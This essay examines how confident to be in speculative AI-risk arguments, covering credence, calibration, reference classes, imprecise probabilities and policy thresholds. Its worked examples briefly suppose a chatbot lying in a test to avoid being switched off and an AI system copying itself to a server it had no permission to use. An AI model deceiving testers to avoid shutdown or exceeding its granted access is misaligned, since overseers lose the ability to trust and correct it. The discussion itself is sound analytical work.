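# How confident to be in speculative arguments about AI risk when evidence is scarce

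## Credence, calibration and claims that cannot yet be tested

The main steps of a speculative argument rest on reasoning, analogy or imagined cases rather than direct observation. Many arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) are speculative because the systems they concern do not exist yet or researchers have observed them only in part. One example is the argument that advanced AI will seek power against its makers' wishes. Nobody can look up whether such claims are true, and experts disagree widely about them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites one researcher who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99% and another who puts it at effectively zero.

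The vocabulary for discussing how confident to be in such claims comes from probability theory and from the psychology of judgement.

### Credence and evidence

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. On a simple account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, that person should find $80 an acceptable price for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. The link between credence and betting is loose, since someone who hates gambling may turn down a bet she expects to win, but it shows why a person's credences in a claim and its denial should add up to 1. Suppose she has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial, and pays $75 for a ticket on the claim and $30 for a ticket on the denial. Exactly one ticket will pay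 out, so she has spent $105 to get $100 back.

This kind of coherence permits very different credences. A credence of 0.02 in power-seeking AI is coherent if paired with 0.98 in its denial, and 0.9 is just as coherent if paired with 0.1. A prior is the credence a person has before some new evidence comes in, and philosophers call the question of which priors are reasonable the problem of the priors. Bayesians, who think the laws of probability govern rational belief, disagree about the answer. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior. Besides coherence, objective Bayesians require a person to spread her credence evenly over certain possibilities unless she has a reason not to, and that requirement has long been controversial.

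Evidence then moves the prior, and the arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its denial, so a credence of 0.2 is the same as odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem, in its odds form, is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

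The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the theorem with death rates. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000 died that year, so the probability that a randomly chosen American died was 0.0087, and the odds were about 0.0088. Of those who died, 57% were 75 or older, compared with about 5.6% of those who survived the year. If we learn that the person was 75 or older, the likelihood ratio is therefore 0.57 divided by 0.056, or roughly 10, which raises the odds to 0.089 and the probability to 0.082.

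Every number in that example comes from a count. People with different priors can often agree on the likelihoods because they know how often the evidence appears when the claim is true, or because the claim logically entails the evidence. With AI there is much less of this common ground. Suppose Ana and Ben both see a chatbot lie in a laboratory test to stop the testers from switching it off, and each starts with a credence of 0.2 that advanced AI will seek power. Ana thinks the lie is four times as probable if advanced AI will seek power as it is if it won't, so her odds go from 1 to 4 up to 4 to 4, and her credence rises to 0.5. Ben thinks a chatbot trained on human stories would lie in this test either way, so his likelihood ratio is 1 and his credence stays at 0.2. They can't settle which ratio is right by counting, because they have no record of past worlds, some with power-seeking AI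 and some without.

### Measuring calibration

Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) point out in *Calibration of Probabilities* that a credence is an internal state, and there is no correct value in the world to compare it with. But researchers can wait to see which claims come true. Calibration is the match between stated credences and outcomes. A person is calibrated if, over the long run, the proportion of true claims among all those to which she gives a certain probability equals that probability.

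To check whether someone is calibrated, researchers collect many of her stated probabilities on claims whose answers they know or will soon know. They group similar probabilities (0.60 to 0.69, say), work out what proportion of the claims in each group are true, and plot that proportion against the group's average stated probability. A calibrated person's points lie on the diagonal. If fewer of the claims are true than her probabilities imply, she is overconfident, and if more are true, she is underconfident.

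Someone who gives a probability of 0.7 to a claim that turns out false has not necessarily made a mistake, because about three in ten of the claims she gives 0.7 should turn out false. But if she gave 0.7 to 10,000 independent claims and only 25 of them were true, something would be wrong with her assessments.

The Brier score turns a record like this into one number, the average squared difference between the credence and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Suppose a person gives 90% to each of ten claims and seven prove true. Each true claim adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to her total and each false one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 0.07 + 2.43 = 2.50, and the mean is 0.25, the same score she would have got by giving 50% to every claim. If she had given 70% to each, every true claim would have added 0.09 and every false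 one 0.49, for a mean of 0.21.

Ten claims is a small sample, though. If each of her claims had an independent 90% chance of being true, seven or fewer would come true about 7% of the time. So the record is some evidence that she is overconfident, but she may have been unlucky.

Calibration is also different from discrimination, which is the ability to give higher credences to the claims that turn out true than to the ones that turn out false. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a way to split the Brier score that separates the two (they follow the meteorological literature in calling discrimination "resolution"). When each claim gets one number, the split is:

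Brier score = c(1 − c) + calibration error − discrimination

Here c is the overall share of claims that are true. The calibration error is the average squared gap between each probability a person gave and the share of claims she gave it to that were true. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and c. For the person who said 90% ten times, this comes to 0.21 + 0.04 − 0 = 0.25. Her discrimination is zero because she gave every claim the same probability.

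Suppose Carla and Dev each judge the same 100 claims, of which 70 are true. Carla gives every claim 70%, which is the base rate, the overall frequency of true claims in the group. She is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which claims to act on. Dev gives 90% to fifty of the claims, of which 45 are true, and 50% to the other fifty, of which 25 are true. He is also perfectly calibrated, and scores 0.17. Someone who gives 5% to every frightening prediction about technology, because most of them fail, might have a decent record like Carla's, but wouldn't help anyone find the few that are right.

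In the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, weather forecasters were quite well calibrated and most other people were overconfident. When people gave a range that they thought had a 98% chance of containing some quantity, the true value fell outside it 20 to 50% of the time instead of 2%. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, thought that weather forecasters did better because they see the same patterns of indicators repeatedly and find out each time what followed. Few other forecasters get this kind of practice. Kahneman and Tversky also found that overconfidence was worse where people knew less. Their respondents' ranges missed the air distance between London and Tel Aviv 15% of the time and the roughly equal distance between New Delhi and Peking 28% of the time. People gave wider ranges for the unfamiliar pair of cities, but not wide enough.

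These questions were about almanac facts, so it would be hard to infer from them how overconfident people are about AI. Still, someone reasoning about a system that nobody has built gets less feedback than a weather forecaster and probably knows less than a person guessing the distance to Peking. Both are reasons to expect overconfidence, as much in people who say the risk is tiny as in people who say it is huge.

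### The inside view and the outside view

There are two broad ways to arrive at a credence. Taking the inside view means judging a case by a model of how it works, while taking the outside view means judging it by how a set of similar cases, called the reference class, turned out. Kahneman and Tversky drew this distinction under the names "internal" and "external" approach. To estimate how long a project will take, a builder can take the inside view and go through the schedule and the possible delays one at a time, or take the outside view and look at how long such buildings usually take.

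An expert's impression of a case can be combined with the average for its class. In an example from Kahneman and Tversky, an expert's impression of a manuscript suggests that it will sell 12,000 copies, while books in its category sell 4,000 on average. The expert thinks that, given two manuscripts, he could pick the better seller 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky convert this into a rough measure of predictability, 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and move the estimate that fraction of the way from the class average to the expert's impression, which gives 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. If he could do no better than chance, the measure would be zero and he should estimate 4,000.

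People tend to neglect the outside view even when it is available. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argue that decision makers have a strong tendency to treat their problems as unique, and that forecasts built on plans and scenarios are too optimistic. The claim that nothing like advanced AI has ever happened before therefore deserves some suspicion, though it could be true. Kahneman says in McKinsey Quarterly that the outside view gives a rough estimate if the reference class is chosen properly, which is hard to do for advanced AI. Even a novel's sales could be compared with those of the author's other books, books on the same topic or hardcover novels in general. Advanced AI could be grouped with earlier technologies, most of which their makers kept under control, or with encounters between a more capable group and a less capable one, many of which went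 badly for the less capable group.

Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some problems are "essentially unique", with little or no relevant record of similar cases. Their examples were the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, and they thought an expert had to rely on the inside view alone in such cases. For some long-term forecasts they suggested changing the question. Nobody in 1977 had data on England's future share of the market in personalised urban transport systems, but one could look at England's current share across many technologies, adjust for the trend, and ask how transport would compare. For AI, one might similarly ask how often complex engineered systems of any kind do things that their makers tried to prevent. Data on that exist, but most of those systems have no goals, so the frequency may have little to do with whether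 AI will seek power.

The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view*, an entry from a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, notes that people now use both terms more loosely, in several related senses, and that Daniel Kokotajlo proposed in 2021 to replace them with less ambiguous ones. When someone takes an outside view in the narrow sense, by stating a reference class and taking a frequency from it, critics at least have something definite to dispute.

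### Why the measurement fails

None of the methods for checking credences works well on the claim that advanced AI will seek power against its makers' wishes.

One problem is that the claim concerns a single case. After the chatbot test, Ana gives it a probability of 0.5 and Ben gives it 0.2. If the claim turns out to be true, Ana will have given the actual outcome 2.5 times the probability Ben did, and if it turns out to be false, Ben will have given the actual outcome 1.6 times the probability Ana did. Neither ratio is strong evidence about whose judgement is better, and there won't be many more transitions to advanced AI on which to compare them.

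The claim also has no date attached, so it may resolve very late or never. If no AI has sought power by 2040, a believer can say that AI isn't advanced enough yet, and can say the same in 2060. Even if the claim eventually resolves, that is too late for anyone to learn from the result as a weather forecaster learns from yesterday's rain.

Vague wording can also make a claim hard to score. Suppose an AI system copies itself to a server it had no permission to use, because this was the quickest way to finish its task. Two people who agree on everything that happened could still disagree about whether the system sought power or just did its job badly, and so score a claim about power-seeking differently. A forecaster can fix this by writing a narrower claim with a clear answer, for instance that by 2035 some AI system will control a million dollars in accounts that its developer did not authorise.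 But someone could be right about the narrower claim and wrong about the danger that made people interested in the original one.

Some outcomes would leave nobody to score the forecasts. If the forecast is the more extreme claim that AI will kill everyone by 2100, anyone alive to calculate Brier scores in 2101 will find that it was false. A forecaster who said 1% will score 0.0001 and one who said 90% will score 0.81, whether the true risk was negligible or humanity was extremely lucky. Bets fail for the same reason. A ticket that pays out only after human extinction is worthless to its owner, so refusing to buy one reveals nothing about a person's credence.

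Calibration is a property of people rather than individual claims, so when a claim about AI risk cannot yet be tested, one could partly base trust in it on how well the people making it did on questions that have been answered. It is uncertain whether skill at short-range questions with clear answers carries over to speculative questions about AI risk.

### Conceptual questions and the meanings of "made-up"

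Some parts of the disagreement would remain however long we waited. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question conceptual if it has no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method for resolving it, but people can still make progress on it by considering and debating arguments. Its main examples are free will, consciousness and most of ethics. Whether the Riemann hypothesis (an unproved statement about prime numbers) is true is not a conceptual question, because mathematicians agree on what a proof would be. Whether a certain chemical can cause cancer is not one either.

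Many topics, including power-seeking AI, raise both conceptual and empirical questions. What should count as seeking power is largely a conceptual question. Whether systems trained in a certain way acquire resources they don't need is an empirical question, although people can only argue about it for systems that don't exist yet.

Cooper and colleagues, who had people rate critiques of arguments for their dataset, think it is easier to judge an argument than its conclusion. Their example is someone who defends utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most good. An objection about infinite amounts of value is sensible if she hasn't addressed the issue, but nearly irrelevant if she has restricted her view to finite cases. People can agree on that without agreeing about utilitarianism. If this is right, someone with no outcomes to check can still find out that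 some of their reasons are bad. That isn't enough to determine how much credence to give a conclusion, since an argument can survive every objection anyone has thought of and still have a false conclusion.

Critics sometimes dismiss AI risk as made up. They may mean that the numbers are invented, as when a person says "10%" with no frequency or calculation behind it. That is a fair criticism of the precision, but the risk may still be real. Leukaemia is a real disease, even though an expert who guesses when a cure will arrive is inventing the date.

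"Speculative" could also mean that somebody invented the scenario, such as a story in which a particular company trains a particular system and the system escapes in the autumn. Hardly anyone expects a story like this to happen exactly as told, but the causes in it may still be real. City planners, for example, write stories about floods that never took place, and the way water flows downhill in those stories is well understood.

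Critics who call an argument about AI risk "made-up" should specify whether they mean its numbers, its scenario or its mechanism. The charge that the mechanism is invented is the most serious. A standard reason to expect AI to seek power is that resources and control are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system with almost any goal would try to get them. The argument fails if trained systems don't work this way, however carefully its numbers are stated or however detailed its scenario is. If they do work this way, the danger exists even if every number and scenario so far has been wrong. A different number or scenario can answer the first two complaints, but only evidence with a likelihood ratio well away from 1 should much change our confidence in the mechanism.

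The question of how confident to be in a speculative argument has three parts. What credence should a person give to its conclusion when she cannot check her answer against a record of similar cases? Why do people who have read the same arguments and seen the same tests give such different credences, as Ana and Ben did? And how do her cognitive tools affect her answer? A cognitive tool is anything a person reasons with, such as intuition, a theory, a quantitative model, a framework she shares with colleagues or, increasingly, an AI assistant. A biased tool can shift her credence without giving her any new evidence, and for claims like these no outcome will arrive in time to correct the shift.

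## Whether to put a number on a speculative claim

Someone who has to act on a speculative claim can give it a single best-guess probability, give it a range, or decline to give it a probability at all. These policies can lead to different decisions. Suppose a minister is considering a safety rule for AI developers. The rule would cost 5 units of whatever she cares about, and it would prevent a catastrophe that would cost 100 units. If p is the probability of the catastrophe without the rule, then:

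expected gain from the rule = 100p − 5

The gain is positive when p is above 5%. Her advisers have all read the same arguments, and their probabilities range from 1% to 30%. At 1% the rule loses 4 units on average, and at 30% it gains 25.

### Stating a single best guess

To get a single number, the minister has to decide how much weight to give each part of the range. If she spreads the weight evenly from 1% to 30%, the average is 15.5% and she adopts the rule. If she gives equal weight to each doubling, so that 1% to 2% gets as much as 10% to 20%, the average is about 8.5% and she still adopts it. But if she gives 90% of the weight to the advisers' lowest estimate and 10% to their highest, the average is 3.9% and she doesn't adopt it.

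Each weighting gives a clear answer, but she can't tell which weighting is right because she has no record of similar cases. In his Slate Star Codex post *If It’s Worth Doing, It’s Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander defends using numbers even in this position. One of his premises is that a rough number carries some information. He describes a student who refused to say how likely his computer was to break down in a given month, because he would be making the number up. Alexander thinks a made-up 5% would be better than nothing even if the true figure were 20%, since it at least records that computers seldom break.

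His other premise is that arithmetic on rough numbers is often more accurate than intuition. In a well-known puzzle, 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive then has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but most doctors guess about 80%. A doctor who had forgotten how common the disease is, and made up a figure of 3%, would calculate 20%, which is still wrong but much closer than most doctors' guess.

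This example favours Alexander because the other two inputs come from counting. A calculation about AI takeover may have no measured inputs. But he wants invented numbers to serve as a second opinion, not to overrule intuition, and he warns that following the arithmetic can lead people to give everything they own to a crazy cult.

Some of Alexander's readers worried about false precision. James Goulding said that "a 0.05 probability" sounds as if it came from a technical manual, while "a fairly small chance" doesn't. Alexander agreed that people should label made-up numbers as made up. Another reader wanted anyone who invents numbers to do a sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see whether the conclusion changes. If the minister does this with her advisers' highest and lowest estimates, she finds that she should adopt the rule when the highest deserves more than about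 14% of the weight, so she knows to ask whether it does.

Another argument for a single number is that nobody can avoid having one. If the minister turns the rule down because of its cost, she has treated the risk as below 5%, whether or not she says so. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, makes the related point that when doing nothing is just one of the options, we have to work with rough and contested probabilities. But the minister's refusal would show only that her credence is below 5%, not whether it is 3% or 0.3%. If she refused because she thinks the government has no right to impose the rule, it wouldn't show even that.

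Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) gives a more formal argument. Elga imagines two bets on some hypothesis, offered in succession. The first loses $10 if the hypothesis is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5, so a person who only wants money would be foolish to turn both down. Someone with a single credence never has reason to turn both down, since the first bet is good at any credence below 60% and the second at any credence above 40%. But for someone whose range is 10% to 80%, each bet is good at one end of the range and bad at the other, so she may reasonably decline the first and then decline the second. Elga looks for a decision rule that would stop her and finds none that he thinks defensible. Treating the two bets as a package would stop her, but he objects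 that once she has declined the first bet, it is hard to see why that past offer should affect whether the second is worth taking.

### Stating a range

The philosopher James Joyce argued, in papers of 2005 and 2010, that a credence should be no more definite than the evidence behind it. Suppose one coin has come up heads in half of several thousand tosses, and another comes from a factory that makes coins of every possible bias, in unknown proportions. Someone who gives each claim a single probability would probably give heads 0.5 for both coins. If she gets the second 0.5 by spreading her credence evenly over the possible biases, she is committed to 90% confidence that the coin's long-run share of heads lies between 5% and 95%, though nothing she knows about the factory supports that. Joyce would have her hold a set of probabilities instead. Philosophers often picture such a set as a committee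 whose members each have a precise opinion and update it by Bayes' theorem.

Defenders of single credences can reply that her credences for the two coins start out equal but respond differently to evidence. If each coin lands heads three times in a row, her credence in heads on the next toss stays at about 0.5 for the first coin and rises to 0.8 for the second. She can therefore report how stable each credence is as well as its value. This answers part of Joyce's complaint, but the 0.8 still depends on the even spread that she had no evidence for.

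In essays from 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni adds the problem of unawareness, which is that an action may have consequences nobody has thought of, or has thought of only vaguely. To average over outcomes, the minister has to weight each one, and she has no grounds for weighting an outcome she can't describe. She also has no grounds for assuming that the unforeseen benefits and harms cancel out. Her safety rule might push research into a country with weaker rules, or have an effect no one has imagined. DiGiovanni concludes that people who want to do the most good for everyone, over the whole future, should often have no view about whether an action is better than its alternative. A common reply is to reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of". That works well enough for a forecast, but the minister would also need to know whether that something is good or bad. But unawareness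 affects doing nothing just as much, so it gives her no reason to prefer inaction.

Ranges also have an odd feature called dilation, which Roger White uses against them in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010). Here is a version of his case. A woman's range for some claim is 10% to 90%. A friend who knows the answer takes a fair coin and covers both faces, writing the correct verdict ("true" or "false") on the heads side and the incorrect one on the tails side. She tosses it and it shows "true", which means that it landed heads if and only if the claim is true. For a committee member who gives the claim probability q, the arithmetic is:

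probability of heads, given that "true" shows = (q × ½) ÷ ½ = q

Her credence in heads was exactly 50% before she looked, and now it ranges from 10% to 90%. If the coin had shown "false", each member would have moved to 1 − q, which gives the same range. So she knew before looking that she would lose her definite opinion about a fair coin. White thinks this is absurd. Joyce accepts it because what she saw ties the coin to the claim, so she should now be equally unsure about both. That seems right as a description of her evidence, but it has a practical drawback. She would happily have bet on heads at two to one before looking, and afterwards she might not, so she could have a reason to avoid free information.

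Marked coins are rare, but anyone with a range needs a rule for acting on it. The minister would act as follows under four such rules.

| Rule | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the option whose worst expected result is least bad | A loss of 5 with the rule, up to 30 without it | Adopt |
| Choose the option with the smallest possible regret | Regret of up to 4 for adopting, up to 25 for not adopting | Adopt |
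| Permit any option that some probability in the range favours | 30% favours adopting, 1% favours not adopting | Either |
| Change the status quo only if every probability favours it | 1% does not favour adopting | Do not adopt |

The worst-case rule also lets the most pessimistic adviser set the estimate alone. If the minister hires someone who says 90%, her estimate of the worst case triples, even if she doesn't trust his judgment. She could instead choose a weight for each end of the range, but that turns the range back into a single number. A range is probably the more honest report of what she knows. But when the threshold for action falls inside it, her decision depends on which rule she chooses, just as it depended before on which number she chose.

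### Declining to state a probability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use probabilities of AI-caused extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they do not object to such forecasts as an academic activity, and accept that private decision makers may find them helpful. But they argue that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a probability could help justify a restriction only if the forecaster could persuade a sceptic of it. They see three ways to do that, and think all of them fail.

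A forecaster could argue inductively, from past cases, as a car insurer does. But critics think the proposed reference classes for human extinction from AI, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A forecaster could also argue deductively, from a model of how the danger works. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. We have no comparable theory of technological progress and its governance.

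That leaves subjective estimates, which a sceptic can accept only by trusting the forecaster's judgement. These estimates vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave extinction from AI by 2100 a probability of 3%, and the median forecasting specialist gave it 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that we can't use track records to decide whom to trust about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1%. That forecaster can overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But if true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two forecasters differ on only about one event in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. To be 95% sure that the better one would come out ahead, we would need on the order of a trillion forecasts scored by the Brier score, or a hundred million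 scored by a logarithmic rule, which penalises confident errors more heavily.

This is a good argument against trusting track records on tiny probabilities, but it applies to forecasts that are too low as well as to those that are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor say that scoring is very sensitive to forecasts that are too low, because the logarithmic penalty is infinite if an event happens after someone gave it a probability of zero. But that penalty applies only if the event happens. If a forecaster gives one in a million to each of a hundred independent events whose true probability is one in a thousand, there is a 90% chance that none of them will happen and her record will look perfect.

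They also concede that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. Price says the same about the probabilities that engineers use, and his example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 when seals in its booster rockets failed after a cold night. NASA's managers had aimed for no more than 1 catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the engineers whom Richard Feynman surveyed for the official inquiry put the risk at about 1 in 100. Neither figure came from a long run of launches. Two of the shuttle's 135 missions ended in disaster, so the engineers' rough estimate was a good one. But the engineers could draw on their knowledge of the shuttle, and nobody has comparable knowledge of a superintelligent AI.

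Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for long-run and unique events are useful in general and can be useful for policy. One reader of the original essay raised what seems to me a bigger problem. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk, and the reader asked how they could know this if the risk is so uncertain. They also want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader thought policies should help if the risk is high, too. Another reader pointed out that a bare probability of doom leaves out what people will do about the danger. The minister needs to know the risk with her rule and the risk without it, and a forecaster's "10%" may not be an estimate of either.

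If the risk is negligible, the minister's rule fails Narayanan and Kapoor's test unless its other benefits are worth at least the 5 units it costs. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a later essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University, they list measures that they think would pass, including early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more research on AI risks. They add that the consequences of a policy are uncertain in direction as well as in size. A 2026 essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, continues the argument. The blogger Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the essay, quotes its objections to extraordinary interventions, including that they restrict activity because of anticipated harms instead of demonstrated ones.

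However, *AI as Normal Technology* also recommends some measures, such as promoting competition and open model releases, that it says might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. It says governments should pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance of needing to control such a system soon would probably not recommend this. So the paper seems to rely on a low credence, even though it doesn't state one.

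### What the false confidence theorem shows

A mathematical result called the false confidence theorem seems to support people who distrust precise probabilities. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, explains it with the example of two satellites that will collide if they pass within 10 metres of each other. The best estimate is that they will hit each other directly. If the error in that estimate follows a two-dimensional bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 metres, and nothing else is known, the probability of a collision is 86%. With a standard deviation of 100 metres, it is only 0.5%, so worse data make the operator 99.5% confident that the satellites will not collide.

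Roughly, the theorem is that when someone uses data to spread precise probabilities over a continuous quantity, there will be some false statement about that quantity in which she is highly confident most of the time. This holds for any level of confidence short of certainty and any frequency short of always. One commenter on the essay thought the proof amounted to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would have been almost certain that the bullet would land outside the circle, and would have been wrong.

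The theorem shows that a probability near 0 or 1 can come from ignorance as easily as from knowledge, and that no one can tell which from the number alone. A person who gives AI takeover a 0.1% chance may have studied it closely, or may just have noticed that takeover is only one of many possible futures. The theorem does not show that precise probabilities are badly calibrated. If the operator's starting assumptions match the encounters that satellites really have, about 99.5% of the encounters she calls 99.5% safe will be safe. Most pairs of satellites do miss each other, so, as several commenters said, an operator who knows little is right to expect a miss.

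According to the essay, people make the same mistake when they say that they know little about a subject, so it would be overconfident to go below 10%. The true frequency might be one in a million, and not knowing it doesn't bring it closer to one in ten. This matters most when someone puts such a guess into a likelihood ratio and treats the result as strong evidence. For satellites, the essay proposes drawing a region of uncertainty around each one and manoeuvring whenever the regions overlap. If each region has a 99% chance of containing its satellite, this caps the collision rate at 2%. A commenter objected that nearly all the manoeuvres would be unnecessary and that some would cause collisions. The minister would face the same objection if she acted on every risk she couldn't rule out.

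### Recording the strength of the knowledge

If one number can't show how much knowledge lies behind it, that knowledge can be rated separately. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) recommends the practice of risk analysts, who give a probability or an interval and then rate the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. An evaluator might say that a model has a 25% to 50% chance of giving inaccurate information. She can compare 25% to the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses, and 50% to the chance of getting one head in one toss. A careful assessment with poor data is still rated weak, because the rating is of the knowledge and not the assessor. Bias in AI hiring tools is much easier to observe than AI catastrophes, yet when Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies of it, they found that 75% of the results came without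 any estimate of variability.

The minister's decision can depend on this rating even if she uses a single number. Suppose she gives 80% of the weight to her lowest adviser and 20% to her highest. Her best guess is then 6.8%, and adopting the rule gains 1.8 units on average. If she could first learn from a study which adviser was right, she would adopt the rule only if the 30% estimate was right, for an average gain of 0.2 × 25 = 5 units. The study is therefore worth up to 3.2 units to her, provided the catastrophe doesn't happen while she waits. If her 6.8% had come from long experience with similar systems, she would have much less reason to commission one.

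Other analysts would change the form of the estimate. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, want assessors to place risks in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and to write down the evidence and assumptions behind each placement. This avoids false precision, but a band from 1% to 10% includes the minister's threshold, so it doesn't show which side of the threshold the risk falls on. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, ask for the causal path from hazard to harm, an estimate of its likelihood, and a statement of the uncertainty. A reader can then dispute a particular link in the path.

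Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, goes further and proposes replacing the single probability with two quantities, belief and plausibility. His brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, describes a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. On their standard definitions, belief in a star is the share of sides known to have one, 1/6, and plausibility is the share not known to be blank, 4/6. Someone who assumed that each unseen side was equally likely to be a star or a blank would give a single probability of 5/12, but a reader given only that number could not tell that half the die was unseen. The possible outcomes are harder to count for AI than for a die.

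### Acting on a weakly grounded probability

Some people think the stakes are so high that these difficulties hardly matter. Price's slogan "big bang, low bar" means that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before we can ignore it. In the minister's case, if the catastrophe would cause 10,000 units of loss instead of 100, the threshold for adopting the rule drops from 5% to 0.05%, and even the adviser with the lowest estimate is in favour. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. He concludes that the burden of proof falls on people who want to set the concern aside.

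The standard objection is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger makes a wild threat and demands money because the probability that it's real, though tiny, isn't zero. Price accepts that his principle could prohibit almost anything if the claimed disaster were large enough. He answers that we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that those probabilities have no basis.

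The conclusions of economic models can also depend mostly on how much is at stake. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) finds that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk of extinction, and might prefer not to develop transformative AI at all if the risk can't be brought to zero. That preference reverses only if the benefit people get from growing richer has no upper limit, because the possible abundance can then outweigh the possible extinction. Even then, the planner would pay a lot for safety.

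In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) tries to assume as little as possible. He says that humanity will develop superintelligent AI sooner or later, that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of its happening within five years, and that we can't be confident of surviving it for long. He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions, because we should not neglect a credible near-term risk of extinction or disempowerment. The 1% is the chance that the technology arrives, not the chance of disaster. If the chance of disaster given its arrival were 10%, the combined chance would be 0.1%, far below the minister's original threshold but above the one for the larger catastrophe.

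A commenter objected that this would justify too much. About 15% of the world's population believes in Hinduism, including far more professors than believe in near-term superintelligence, and the stakes would be very large if it were true. The commenter asked whether everyone should therefore give it more than a 1% chance and act accordingly. Another commenter replied that superintelligent AI, unlike supernatural claims, doesn't conflict with known science, and that serious companies are spending huge sums trying to build it. He suggested that a 25% chance over a century comes to 2.5% per decade, and that even a fifth of that for the next decade, or 0.5%, would be worth worrying about. This reply is sensible, but 0.5% is below the minimum that Chappell thinks reasonable.

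I think the objection is stronger against expensive precautions than against cheap ones. Chappell leaves open what form the response should take, and research or monitoring doesn't cost much if the worry is mistaken. Narayanan and Kapoor support much of both, for their own reasons. But a licence requirement or a ban on open models could cost a lot and might make things worse. For those, the minister still has to know whether the risk is above her threshold and how much her rule would reduce it.

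## Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong

Each of the minister's advisers reached a probability through an argument that could contain a mistake. Suppose one of them calculates that the risk of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that this is the probability of the catastrophe only if the calculation is right. Among a billion calculations that looked equally careful, many would have hidden flaws.

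### The formula

Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument is sound. X can happen when the argument is sound or when it isn't, so:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not-A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the conditional probability of the other. Applying this to both terms gives the formula that Ord and colleagues use:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

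The adviser's calculation supplies only P(X given A). The minister has to supply P(A), the probability that the argument is sound, and P(X given not-A), the probability she would give to the catastrophe if the argument turned out to be unsound. This last probability is her fallback.

Ord and colleagues suppose that the calculation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that the risk is one in a thousand if it is. Then:

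P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the adviser's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the calculation had given one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million. The minister would therefore gain little from refining the calculation, and more from paying someone to look for mistakes in it.

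The formula also applies to arguments for a high risk. Suppose a researcher argues that the risk of an AI takeover is 90%. The minister thinks the argument is 60% likely to be sound, and would put the risk at 10% if the argument failed. Her total is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%. If she instead put the risk at 30% in that case, her total would be 66%.

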